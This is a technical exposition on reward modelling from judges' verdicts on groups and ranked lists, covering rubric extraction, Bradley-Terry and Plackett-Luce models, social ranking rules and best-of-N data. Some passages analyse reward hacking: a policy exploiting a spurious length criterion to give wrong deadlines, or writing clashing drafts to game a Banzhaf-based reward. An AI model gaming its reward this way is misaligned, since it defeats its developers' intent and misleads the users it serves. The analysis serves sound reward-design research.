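Most recent work on extracting criteria starts from preferences between two single replies, so it is only indirect evidence about groups. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce people's choices. The model suggests principles that could explain each choice, and the method merges near-duplicates. For each remaining principle, the method then records a vote on every pair, either for the first reply, for the second or "not relevant". It keeps the principles with the most correct votes minus incorrect ones, and drops any that apply to less than 10% of pairs.

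In one test, the researchers reversed people's choices so that the model couldn't succeed by relying on its default preferences. Without principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With principles extracted from only 65 pairs, it matched 66% of unseen choices. Removing the testing and filtering steps did more harm than any other change, so much of the method's value comes from checking the model's proposed principles against the data.

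Movva and colleagues studied seven preference datasets without choosing the possible criteria in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input with a few active features, on the difference between two replies' embeddings. A language model then described each feature in words. With about four active features per pair, these descriptions captured 67% of the improvement over chance that a conventional reward model achieved. They also matched the reasons people had written for their choices 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

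The preferences that a data set can measure may differ from those that its judges express. If every reply in both groups is polite, no verdict can show whether the judge prefers polite replies. Checking how the groups differ can expose this problem before anyone pays for judgments.

The expressed preferences can also be unwelcome. On LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' answers, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points with length held constant, and the votes often favoured toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples raised safety by 37% on a benchmark without reducing general performance. The researchers could make this correction because they had a readable description of the preference.

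The best recent results come from criteria designed to separate close cases. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model what distinguishes two particular replies, instead of what makes a reply good in general. They stored the answers in a bank of criteria, learned which ones apply to which prompts, and kept adding criteria for the pairs that the system still got wrong. They tested the bank on RubricBench, a benchmark of reply pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. The same judging model chose the right reply 59.0% of the time with criteria it wrote itself, 82.8% with criteria from the bank and 83.1% with criteria written by people. The gap between the bank and human criteria was larger on safety questions, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

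To turn criteria into a reward for one reply, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum:

r(y) = w₁s₁(y) + … + wₖsₖ(y)

Each sᵢ is the median of three separate judgments and is 0 for no credit, 0.5 for partial credit or 1 for full credit. Suppose a correct deadline has weight 3, answering the question has weight 2 and a friendly tone has weight 1. A reply that gets full credit for the deadline, half for the answer and none for tone earns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 out of 6. It earns the same 4 points whether it came from the preferred group or the other one.

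*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such scores can always be turned back into preferences, but not the reverse, because a preference doesn't identify which criteria a reply met. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) takes a simpler approach for generated images. A judge compares two outputs using the extracted criteria, and the winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. This discards the margin, so a slightly better output earns as much as a far better one.

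Part of the support vector method also depends on comparing replies. For each criterion, the judge decides whether each reply passes, which contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the comparison, and then adds or subtracts 0.25 depending on which reply it prefers. A company can add up the passes for a single reply, but it can't apply the 0.25 adjustment without a second reply, so it can't assume that scoring replies one at a time will match the 82.8%.

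### If the stated criterion is wrong

A bad criterion can make a judge less accurate than no criterion at all. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) gave two trained judging models checklists of varying quality for 300 difficult pairs of replies. The table shows how often each model picked the right reply.

| Checklist | Judge based on Tulu3-8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
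| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 graded the checklists partly by how well they separated the right reply from the wrong one, so some of the gap between the last two rows comes from the grading itself. Even so, these judges followed misleading criteria in cases where they would have been more accurate without a checklist. In response, Kawabata and Sugawara trained a judge to label each checklist as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. On a broader benchmark, this raised the Qwen-based judge's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.8%.

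A common safeguard is to keep a set of criteria only if a judge applying it reaches the known preference. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) both use this filter, and *Auto-Rubric* (2025) refines its criteria by checking them against each pair before compressing them into a small core set. The filter removes criteria that contradict the verdict but can't remove those that agree with it for the wrong reason. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

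Suppose the replies in group 1 are also longer, and the model outputs "gives a fuller explanation" instead of "quotes the correct deadline". Rewarding length would help at first, because long replies more often contain the right deadline. But the policy can learn to write long replies that give customers the wrong deadline, and these would still get a high reward.

Random labelling errors in expanded pairs matter less as verdicts accumulate, but a wrong criterion introduces the same error into every reply's score. The company loses everything else the judge noticed, because the original verdicts no longer affect the reward. A conventional reward model could also learn to reward length from the same groups, but a person can read the criterion "gives a fuller explanation" and question it before training starts. Findeis and colleagues accept that a conventional model may be preferable when accuracy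 matters most.

If the company already suspects length, it can control for length. Movva and colleagues include the difference in length when they estimate how much each feature matters, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the idea to any variable a researcher names. Neither method helps if length and correctness always occur together in the groups.

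The support desk can separate the correct deadline from the fuller explanation by building new groups, for example short replies with the correct deadline and long replies with a wrong one. If the judge prefers the short replies, a fuller explanation can't have been the main reason for the original verdict. Both groups should be similar in tone and in how well they answer the rest of the question, or the new verdict will be as hard to interpret as the first.

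## Estimating each output's worth from many overlapping group comparisons

Suppose the judge compares replies in groups of two and prefers A and B to C and D. This doesn't show whether A or B deserves the credit, and turning the verdict into labelled pairs would treat both as winners. If the judge also compares A and C with B and D, the new verdict helps to separate A from B because they are now in opposing groups.

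With enough regroupings of this kind, the company can use all the verdicts together to estimate a *worth* for each reply. Rating individual players from team results poses the same problem. Huang, Lin and Weng (2008) developed models for it in *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons* and tested them on bridge matches.

### Adding strengths or adding log-strengths

In one common form of the Bradley-Terry model, each reply has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability a / (a + b), where a and b are their strengths. This matches the earlier formula if a reply's score is the logarithm of its strength.

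One way to extend the model to groups is to add the members' strengths:

P(AB beats CD) = (a + b) / (a + b + c + d)

Huang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the strengths. A reply's worth is v = log(strength), a group's worth is the sum of its members' worths, and the usual Bradley-Terry formula compares the two totals. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying strengths, so

P(AB beats CD) = ab / (ab + cd)

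The two versions agree for single replies but can differ sharply for groups. Suppose A has strength 8, B has 0.1, and C and D both have 2. If strengths add, AB beats CD 67% of the time (8.1 against 4). If log-strengths add, which is the same as multiplying the strengths, AB wins only 17% of the time (0.8 against 4) because B's weakness greatly lowers the group's total. The log-strength version therefore suits a judge who reacts strongly to one bad reply, while adding strengths suits a judge who is mainly impressed by the best one.

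The log-strength version is also easier to fit. If AB beats CD, the loss is log(1 + e^−D), where D is the worth of AB minus the worth of CD. This curve bends upwards everywhere, and D only adds and subtracts individual worths. The total loss over all verdicts is therefore *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so any minimum that a fitting procedure reaches is the lowest possible.

When strengths add, the loss for the same verdict is log(a + b + c + d) − log(a + b). The first term is concave and the second is convex, so the loss may have several separate minima, and the fitted strengths can depend on where the fitting starts. For single replies, switching to log-strengths solves this, because the log of the winner's strength is then its worth. This doesn't work for groups because the log of a sum isn't the sum of the logs.

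Convexity makes the answer easier to find even if the assumption is wrong. Huang and colleagues found the two versions about equally accurate on classification problems with up to 26 classes. If a company calculates the worths with a neural reward model, the loss is convex in the scores but not in the network's parameters. The company can still train the model by adding up the scores in each group and comparing the totals.

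### Why a win rate can mislead

The simplest alternative is to score each reply by the share of comparisons its groups win, but this ignores which other replies were in those groups.

Suppose reply A has a worth of 2, and replies B, C and D all have a worth of 0. Any group with A then beats a group without A 88% of the time. The judge compares AB with CD 80 times, AC with BD 10 times and AD with BC 10 times. On average, B's groups win 73% of their comparisons, while C's and D's win only 20%, because B usually appears with A. The log-strength model gives B, C and D the same worth because A's group wins equally often whichever of them is with A.

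If each arrangement appears equally often, the win rates of B, C and D are also equal. A win rate is therefore a reasonable quick measure in a balanced design. Huang and colleagues cite a similar result for single items. Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model give the same ranking if every pair of items is compared equally often and each item in the pair wins at least once.

### What the comparisons can determine

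Suppose the company collects about 100 verdicts on each of the three ways to split four replies into two pairs. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, rounded here to whole numbers.

| Comparison | A | B | C | D | Wins for A's group, out of 100 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB against CD | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 95 | 3 |
| AC against BD | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 88 | 2 |
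| AD against BC | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 27 | −1 |

The four middle columns form the *comparison matrix*. Each row has a 1 for every reply on one side, a −1 for every reply on the other side and, in larger problems, a 0 for every reply that isn't taking part. The worths have to satisfy one equation per row:

v(A) + v(B) − v(C) − v(D) = 3

v(A) − v(B) + v(C) − v(D) = 2

v(A) − v(B) − v(C) + v(D) = −1

Adding the last two equations gives 2v(A) − 2v(B) = 1, so A is worth 0.5 more than B. Adding the other pairs of equations shows that A is worth 1 more than C and 2.5 more than D. A, B, C and D are therefore worth 1, 0.5, 0 and −1.5, though adding the same constant to all four values would fit equally well, as with comparisons of single replies.

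The comparison of AB with CD alone can't determine the separate worths of A and B. Worths of 1 and 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 5 and −3.5 all fit it. Even with the comparison of AC and BD, the company can't tell whether A or B is better. A has faced D both times and B has faced C both times, so the verdicts determine only the difference in worth between A and D and between B and C. If the log-odds for AD against BC had been −3 instead of −1, the worths of A, B, C and D would have been 0.5, 1, 0.5 and −2, and B would have been the best reply.

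In general, Huang and colleagues prove, the best-fitting worths are unique exactly when the *rank* of the matrix (the number of rows left after removing any that can be calculated from the others) equals the number of members. This can't happen with equal group sizes, because every row sums to zero and adding the same amount to every worth leaves the fit unchanged. The company can then reach a rank of at most one below the number of replies, which is enough to determine all the differences between their worths. The researchers' bridge data have this limit, since every match has two partnerships on each side.

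Two replies that always appear together have identical columns in the matrix. Huang and colleagues point out that the model can merge them into a single "virtual player", because any division of their total worth fits equally well. To get a unique answer, they add a small penalty on large worths. After the single comparison of AB and CD, this penalty gives A and B about 0.75 each, and C and D about −0.75 each. A and B may look equally good in the results although the judge never compared them with each other. The company should therefore check the matrix's rank before adding a penalty.

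Comparing groups of unequal size can also determine the common level of the worths. If AB faces C, adding 1 to every worth adds 2 to one side and 1 to the other, which changes the prediction. But this is valid only if the judge adds up the replies' worths. If the judge compares averages, the company should divide each entry in the matrix by the size of that reply's group. Each row then sums to zero again, so the comparisons determine only the differences between worths.

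Another difficulty is that the log-odds are infinite if AB wins every time. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) covers the equivalent problem for single items, where the model has no best-fitting strengths if some item never wins. A common remedy is to add one to both the win and loss counts. A single win with no losses then gives log-odds of log 2, or 0.69.

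Near-unanimous results also have too much influence if the company solves the equations by least squares. One more win in 100 changes the log-odds by 0.04 when added to 50 wins, but by 0.70 when added to 98. In the bridge data, least squares ranked eight partnerships at least ten places away from where two other fitting methods put them. Five of the eight had played in matches where a weak team beat a strong one by an extreme margin. Maximising the probability of the verdicts directly is a better default because it is less sensitive to such results.

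### How to compose the groups

Groups should be reshuffled often so that each reply is grouped with, and compared against, different replies. No two replies should always be in the same group, and the comparisons should connect all the replies. With equal-sized groups, n replies need at least n − 1 different comparisons, and more if the verdicts are noisy.

For eight replies, the following seven comparisons are enough:

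- 1234 against 5678
- 1256 against 3478
- 1278 against 3456
- 1357 against 2468
- 1368 against 2457
- 1458 against 2367
- 1467 against 2358

Any two replies are on the same side in three comparisons and on opposite sides in four. Because of this balance, a reply's worth is the sum of the log-odds in favor of its side, divided by eight. The four-reply example is similarly balanced, so A's worth is (3 + 2 − 1) / 4 = 1.

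A judge who has just read all eight replies may find it easier to rank them than to make seven group comparisons. The method is more useful when the judge can only compare whole groups, or when the company already has many verdicts on overlapping groups. If the judge gives margins, such as "group 1 is better by three points", the company can use them in place of the log-odds. Huang and colleagues also developed versions for this case.

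A policy in training rarely writes exactly the same reply twice, so replies won't recur in new groups unless the company reuses them. The company can either draw groups from a fixed pool of replies or fit a reward model that calculates worth from a reply's content. With a reward model, the features have to appear in different combinations. If correct deadlines and a friendly tone always occur together, the comparisons can't separate their effects, just as they can't separate the effects of two players who always play together. For comparisons between single items, Fang and colleagues describe a similar rank condition that covers both the comparisons and the items' features.

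### What the bridge matches showed

Huang and colleagues tested their models on the qualifying stage of the 2005 Bermuda Bowl, a leading bridge tournament. This stage had 22 teams, 69 partnerships and 231 matches. Most teams had three fixed partnerships and chose two of them for each match.

The researchers first checked how well each method predicted the matches used to fit it. They counted only the clear cases, in which the method ranked every partnership on one side above every partnership on the other. The log-strength model got 6 of 51 such matches wrong (12%), the model that adds strengths got 9 of 57 wrong (16%), and the win rate got 35 of 132 wrong (27%).

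The win rate also tended to rank partnerships close to where their teams finished. The team U.S.A.2 finished second, and the log-strength model ranked one of its partnerships 1st and another 65th, while the win rate ranked them 2nd and 25th. These two partnerships each played 17 of the team's 21 matches, so they must have played together 13 times. The model could distinguish them only by the eight matches in which one played without the other, so little evidence supports the gap between 1st and 65th place.

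Huang and colleagues repeatedly fitted the models to 162 matches and predicted the other 69. All the methods picked the winning side only slightly better than guessing would, and the new models did no better than the win rate. The researchers attribute this to the schedule. Any two teams met only once, so the partnerships in each test match had never faced each other in the training data, and indirect comparisons helped little.

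The lack of regrouping probably also contributed, since a partnership could only play alongside one or two others. The support desk can mix its replies much more freely, but it should still leave some group verdicts out of the fit and check that the estimated worths predict them before using the estimates as rewards.

### When the judge only ranks the sets

All of these models assume that members' worths add up in some form. Suppose the company doesn't want to assume this, and the judge only ranks sets from best to worst. Deriving a ranking of the members from this ranking of sets is called the *social ranking problem*.

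If we give the sets numbers that match their ranking and then calculate each member's average contribution, the result can depend on which numbers we choose. *An Ordinal Banzhaf Index for Social Ranking* (2019) gives an example with three members, in which A ranks above BC, BC above B, and B above AC. With scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1.1, A contributes more than B on average, but lowering the last score to 0.9 makes B contribute more without changing the ranking. Calculating numerical credit such as a Shapley value therefore requires real scores, not just a ranking.

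Another way to compare replies A and B is to group each with the same other replies and check whether the judge prefers AC to BC, AD to BD, and so on. If a group's worth is the sum of its members' worths, the better reply wins every such comparison, because the other replies contribute the same amount to both sides. Difficulties arise when the winner depends on which other replies are in the group.

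Moretti and Öztürk, in *Ordinal power relations and social rankings*, studied two conditions that seem reasonable for any ranking rule:

- *Dominance*: if A does at least as well as B in every company, A should rank at least as high. If A also does strictly better in at least one company, A should rank strictly higher.
- *Symmetry*: only the number of wins at each set size should matter. In particular, if A and B beat each other equally often at every size, they should tie.

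They prove that with more than three items, no rule can meet both conditions for every possible ranking of the sets. Their proof uses four replies. The judge finds A, B and C equally good alone and can't separate the sets of three, but ranks the pairs in this order:

AC > BC > AB > AD = BD > CD

A beats B when each is paired with C and ties with B when each is paired with D, so by dominance A ranks above B. C beats B when each is paired with A (AC > AB) but loses to B when each is paired with D (BD > CD), so by symmetry B and C tie. Similarly, C beats A when each is paired with B but loses to A when each is paired with D, so A and C also tie. But if A ties with C and C ties with B, then A must tie with B, which contradicts dominance.

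With exactly three items, Moretti and Öztürk find only two rules that meet both conditions. One uses only the judge's ranking of single replies, and the other only the judge's ranking of pairs.

A majority rule ranks one reply above another if it wins in more of the groups that either could join. This rule meets both conditions, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. In another of their examples, the judge ranks the single replies B > A > C and the pairs BC > AC > AB > AD > CD > BD, and can't separate the relevant sets of three. The table shows which reply wins each comparison.

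| Companions | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | A |
| The other reply from A, B and C | B | C | C |
| D | A | C | A |
| Both others | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Majority | B | C | A |

B ranks above A, A above C, and C above B. No set of rewards can match this cycle, because B's reward would have to be higher than itself.

Moretti and Öztürk also considered a condition called *independence*, under which the order of A and B depends only on how they compare in the same company. Independence and symmetry together make every reply tie when only one set size contains any differences and each reply beats every other in at least one company. Independence and dominance together can force a rule to follow one set size and ignore the others, for example when A always beats B in pairs but always loses to B in sets of three.

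Rankings of sets can still be useful, but these results mean that when which reply is better depends on the other replies in the set, the company has to choose which condition to give up.

### Two rules that always give a ranking

*Ranking objects from a preference relation over their subsets* (Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti, 2017) introduced the *lexicographic* rule, which gives priority to the best sets. It ranks members by how often they appear in the top-ranked sets, then breaks ties by their counts at the next level down, and so on. The table applies the rule to the pairs from the impossibility proof. If D on its own also ties with the other single replies, the single replies and the sets of three don't affect the order, because each of those levels adds the same count for every reply.

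| Pairs, from best to worst | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AD and BD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and C tie on the best pair, and C wins on the next best. The final order is C, A, B, D. It satisfies dominance, since A is above B, but violates symmetry by placing C above both.

A reversed version of this rule starts with the worst sets and penalises the replies that appear in them most often. It gives the order A, B, C, D, so C falls from first place to third. This version suits a support desk that mainly wants to avoid bad replies. *Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) shows that both versions always respect dominance.

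With the version that starts at the top, the judge needn't rank the bad sets carefully. Bernardi and colleagues prove that this version is the only rule that meets three conditions, one of which is that splitting the lowest level more finely never reverses a strict order already reached. But a few sets at the top decide almost everything. If the judge swapped AC and BC by mistake, A and B would swap places too. Allouche, Escoffier and colleagues call this the best sets' "quasi-dictatorial power" in *Social Ranking Manipulability for the CP-Majority, Banzhaf and Lexicographic Excellence Solutions*.

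*Lexicographic solutions for coalitional rankings* (Algaba, Moretti and colleagues, 2021) proposes versions that also favour members of small sets. This makes sense if a reply probably deserves more credit when a pair succeeds than when a set of eight does.

The *ordinal Banzhaf* rule instead counts how often adding a reply moves a set up the ranking, and subtracts the number of times it moves a set down. The result is a number for each reply, so the rule can't go in circles. However, the judge has to rank sets of different sizes against one another, and the rule ignores how much a reply helps. *An Ordinal Banzhaf Index for Social Ranking* gives this example:

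ABC > AB > A > BC > C > AC > B > no reply

Adding B always improves the set, so B scores 4. Adding A improves the set three times but makes the set {C} worse, so A scores 3 − 1 = 2. But if the sets have values of 10, 9, 8, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, A adds 5.25 points on average and B adds only 2.75. The paper shows that A has the higher average for any values that fit this ranking of the sets.

The rule can also violate dominance. Suppose replies A, B and C have fixed worths of 4, 2 and 1, and a set's value is the sum of its members' worths. Adding any reply then improves the set, so all three get the same ordinal Banzhaf score, even though A is the best.

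Using these scores as rewards carries a further risk for the company. Allouche and colleagues show that a member can sometimes rise in the ordinal Banzhaf ranking by making its own sets worse. In their example, A scores 4, C scores 3 and B scores 2. If B lowers the set BC below B alone, C's score drops to 1 while B's stays at 2, and B moves into second place. A policy trained on such scores could learn to write drafts that clash with the others. They prove that members can't gain in this way under the lexicographic rule, so it is safer for training than the Banzhaf ranking.

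### Incomplete rankings and several criteria

The number of possible sets roughly doubles with each extra reply, so a judge soon can't rank them all. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (Fritz and Moretti, 2026) reduces the work when adding a reply never makes a set worse, because the judge then only has to name the smallest sets that reach each level of the ranking.

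Suppose a support agent needs a set of drafts that contains enough information to answer a customer. Draft C is enough alone, A and B are enough together, and D contains nothing useful. These two minimal sufficient sets, C and AB, determine all the others. C appears in eight sufficient sets, A and B in six each, and D in five, so the lexicographic rule ranks C first, A and B equal second, and D last. D's count is high only because a sufficient set stays sufficient when D is added, so the counts would be poor rewards.

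The judge may also rank sets separately for accuracy and tone, or several judges may each rank only some of the sets. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (Suzuki, 2026) shows that no extension of the lexicographic rule to several rankings keeps all its usual properties while meeting even one of three natural conditions for combining rankings. One condition is that if A ranks above B on both accuracy and tone, A should rank above B overall.

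Suzuki's proposed solution builds on an older voting rule by Amartya Sen. Under Sen's rule, one option ranks above another only if at least one voter prefers it and no voter prefers the other. All remaining pairs count as ties. The results don't always form a single ranking, since A can tie with B and B with C while A is still above C. A company that needs one number per reply would have to decide how much accuracy matters compared with tone, because the rankings don't contain that information.

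## When the judge ranks the outputs in a list

If the support judge ranks individual replies instead of sets of them, the company no longer has to work out which reply in a set earned the verdict. But a rank only places a reply relative to the others in its list, so third place among eight excellent replies looks the same as third place among eight terrible ones. To turn ranks into scores, the company needs a model of how a judge produces a ranking.

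### The Plackett-Luce model

The *Plackett-Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best reply in the list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a reply is its strength divided by the total strength of the replies not yet picked. As in the Bradley-Terry model, a reply with score r has strength e^r.

Suppose replies A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 4/7, then B over C with probability 2/3, and C comes last automatically:

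P(A, B, C) = 4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 8/21 ≈ 0.38

For a list of K replies in the order y₁ to y_K, the probability is the product of K − 1 such fractions, where the i-th fraction is

e^r(yᵢ) / (e^r(yᵢ) + … + e^r(y_K))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product. Each choice pushes up the score of the chosen reply by 1 minus its predicted chance of being chosen, and pushes down the score of each other remaining reply by that reply's predicted chance. If the judge ranks A, B, C, the first choice pushes A by 0.43, B by −0.29 and C by −0.14. The second pushes B by 0.33 and C by −0.33. The totals are 0.43 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.48 for C. B hardly moves because its predicted rank was already near the middle.

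A ranks above B in three of the six possible orders, to which the model gives probabilities of 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21. These add up to 2/3, the same probability the Bradley-Terry model gives for strengths of 4 and 2. More generally, *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that a ranking of some replies has the same probability whether they formed the whole list or part of a longer one. The company can therefore train one reward model on lists of different lengths.

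### Whole rankings or pairs

The InstructGPT paper splits each ranking into pairs instead of fitting it as a whole. For the order A, B, C, the probabilities that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C are 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3. Their product is 0.36, compared with 0.38 for the ranking as a whole. The numbers differ because separate comparisons can form a circle, for example with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A ranking can't contain a circle, but three independent comparisons would form one 18% of the time.

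This matters little for the scores themselves. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge to the true reward if it is a linear function of known features and the judge follows the Plackett-Luce model. Fitting the whole ranking gives less noisy scores when data are plentiful. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reaches similar error bounds for the two methods when the rankings are complete. If a judge repeatedly ranks the same eight equally good replies, splitting needs about 13% more rankings for the same precision.

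Treating the pairs as independent does more harm to estimates of certainty. In the same case, a formula that counts the 28 pairs as 28 separate comparisons would understate the variance of the scores by a factor of three.

Splitting a ranking into pairs can cause overfitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. The developers solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch element. Lambert adds that averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs stops long lists from dominating.

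Sometimes the company needs independent comparisons, for instance to test whether a human judge and an AI judge have the same preferences. It can then divide the eight replies into four pairs before looking at the ranking, so that no reply appears twice. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses this method for rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model. The method discards 24 of the 28 possible pairs, so it is better for testing than for training.

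### When the judge ranks only some of the replies

The company keeps only the fractions in the product that correspond to choices the judge made. That means the first fraction if the judge names only the best reply, and the first three if the judge ranks the top three of eight.

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) uses such verdicts to train a policy without a separate reward model. The method defines a reply's reward by how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the original model was, then adjusts the policy to make the judge's choices probable. Tang and Feng object to the common practice of scoring several replies and keeping only the best and worst, because it discards information and can distort the preferences. In tests on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, their methods consistently outperformed competitive baselines.

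Splitting partial rankings into pairs needs more care. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain which pairs are safe to use. The company may count a reply as a winner only if the verdict determines exactly which replies rank above and below it. It must then pair that reply with every reply below it and weight these pairs equally. A top-three verdict meets this condition for each of the three, but a verdict that names only the worst reply gives no usable pairs.

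The error can be large. If replies A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a judge who names only the worst reply picks C 61% of the time, B 29% and A 10%. If the company splits "C is worst" into "A beats C" and "B beats C", and does the same for the other verdicts, it would estimate strengths of 5.8, 2.1 and 1 even with unlimited data. The correct method adds up the probabilities of all the full rankings that fit the verdict. With eight replies and only the worst one known, there are 5,040 such rankings, so it is easier to ask the judge for the best reply instead.

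*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) presents software that extends the Plackett-Luce model to handle ties. The software also adds a few made-up comparisons with an imaginary item, which keep the scores of unbeaten replies finite and pull all scores slightly closer together.

### Pairing the best of N with another reply

Much of the preference data for language models comes from a judge picking only the best reply from a list of N replies to a prompt. Developers pair that reply with a rejected one and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, 2026) work out what reward this produces when the judge always picks the truly best reply.

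The simplest case to analyse is one in which developers draw the rejected reply separately from the same policy. With unlimited data, the learned reward is, up to a constant for each prompt,

r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y))

where P_base(y) is the chance that the policy writes reply y, and P_best(y) is the chance that y is the winner among N replies. Let F be the share of the policy's replies that are no better than y. If every individual reply is rare, the formula becomes (N − 1) × log F, plus a constant. If the rejected reply is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the reward becomes (N − 1) × log(F / (1 − F)). Both rewards rise with F, so they preserve the true order of the replies, provided that there are no ties.

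The table shows how far apart these formulas place replies at different points in the policy's range.

| Rejected reply | N | Median reply minus 10th percentile | 90th percentile minus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Independent draw | 8 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Worst of a separate N | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Worst of a separate N | 8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The learned reward depends only on where a reply ranks among the policy's own replies. The reward gap between the best replies and the median is the same whether the best are slightly better or far better. When the rejected reply is independent, the learned reward also separates bad replies from average ones much more than average ones from good ones.

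In practice, developers usually take the rejected reply from the same list as the winner, either picking it at random or choosing the worst. The better reply then wins every pair, so an unrestricted model could lower its loss forever by widening the gaps between scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model's scores are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the independent cases as N grows. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) with a random rejected reply, and exponentially with the worst one. The order is therefore only approximately right, especially when N is small.

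A larger N widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from few labels, but also concentrates the comparisons on the best replies, so the data contain little information about how average replies compare. In a simulation with independent rejected replies, a larger N was better when labels were scarce, but with 131,072 labels, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

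Pukdee and colleagues also tested this on real prompts, with replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and labels from an existing reward model. Training on 2,048 labels with N = 16 was as accurate as training on 8,192 with N = 2, but required twice as many generated replies. As labels increased, accuracy with smaller values of N caught up with accuracy with larger ones but never exceeded it.

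This fourfold saving is measured in labels, and each choice of a winner counts as one label even when the judge has to read 16 replies. Finding the best of 16 replies with a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The researchers suggest that a simple tournament needs only log₂ N, which would be four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 labels would need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N saves the judge time only if the best option is easy to spot, as it may be with images but rarely is with support replies.

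The choice of replies also affects what the reward model learns. The learned gap between two replies grows faster with N when more of the policy's replies fall between them in quality. On a safety data set, adding low-scoring replies improved the reward model, while adding high-scoring ones made it substantially worse. If the support desk mainly wants to separate harmful replies from acceptable ones, its lists should include plenty of mediocre replies.

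### Building a ranking one comparison at a time

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method for ranking the trajectories of simulated robots without asking a person to remember many clips at once. The person compares two trajectories at a time, judging each new one against either the previous one or the best so far. If A beats B and B beats C, SeqRank adds the pair "A beats C" without asking the person.

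Comparing each new trajectory with the previous one yields 1.39 pairs per judgment on average, and comparing it with the best so far yields 2. Relative to ordinary pairwise comparison, comparing with the best so far raised average reward by 29% on movement tasks and the success rate by 25% on manipulation tasks. Hwang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of pairs per judgment and the dependence among them.

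In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) build a complete ranking by binary search. A person compares each new trajectory with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it has a place. Trajectories that the person finds equally good share a place. Ranking eight trajectories this way takes at most 17 comparisons and yields 28 pairs. The data is less varied, though, because 17 separate comparisons would have covered 34 trajectories. They therefore also build several shorter lists as an alternative to one long one.

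They trained reward models on these rankings with both kinds of loss, and splitting the rankings into pairs usually worked better than the Plackett-Luce loss. The proof by Zhu and colleagues applies only when the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, so this result doesn't contradict it. Both robot methods also assume that preferences contain no cycles. If the person makes a mistake in the first comparison of a binary search, the trajectory lands in the wrong half of the list and several of the resulting pairs are wrong.

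### How a near copy distorts the scores

In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of choosing A over B are the ratio of their strengths, whatever else is in the list. This is Luce's choice axiom, a version of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The axiom fails when a list contains nearly identical outputs.

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the company adds a reply that repeats A in slightly different words. A judge who sees the two versions of A as one option still chooses B half the time, but the model gives B a one-third chance.

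| Situation | A | Near copy of A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B in the list | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| Copy added, Plackett-Luce prediction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Copy added, judge who treats the copies as one | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

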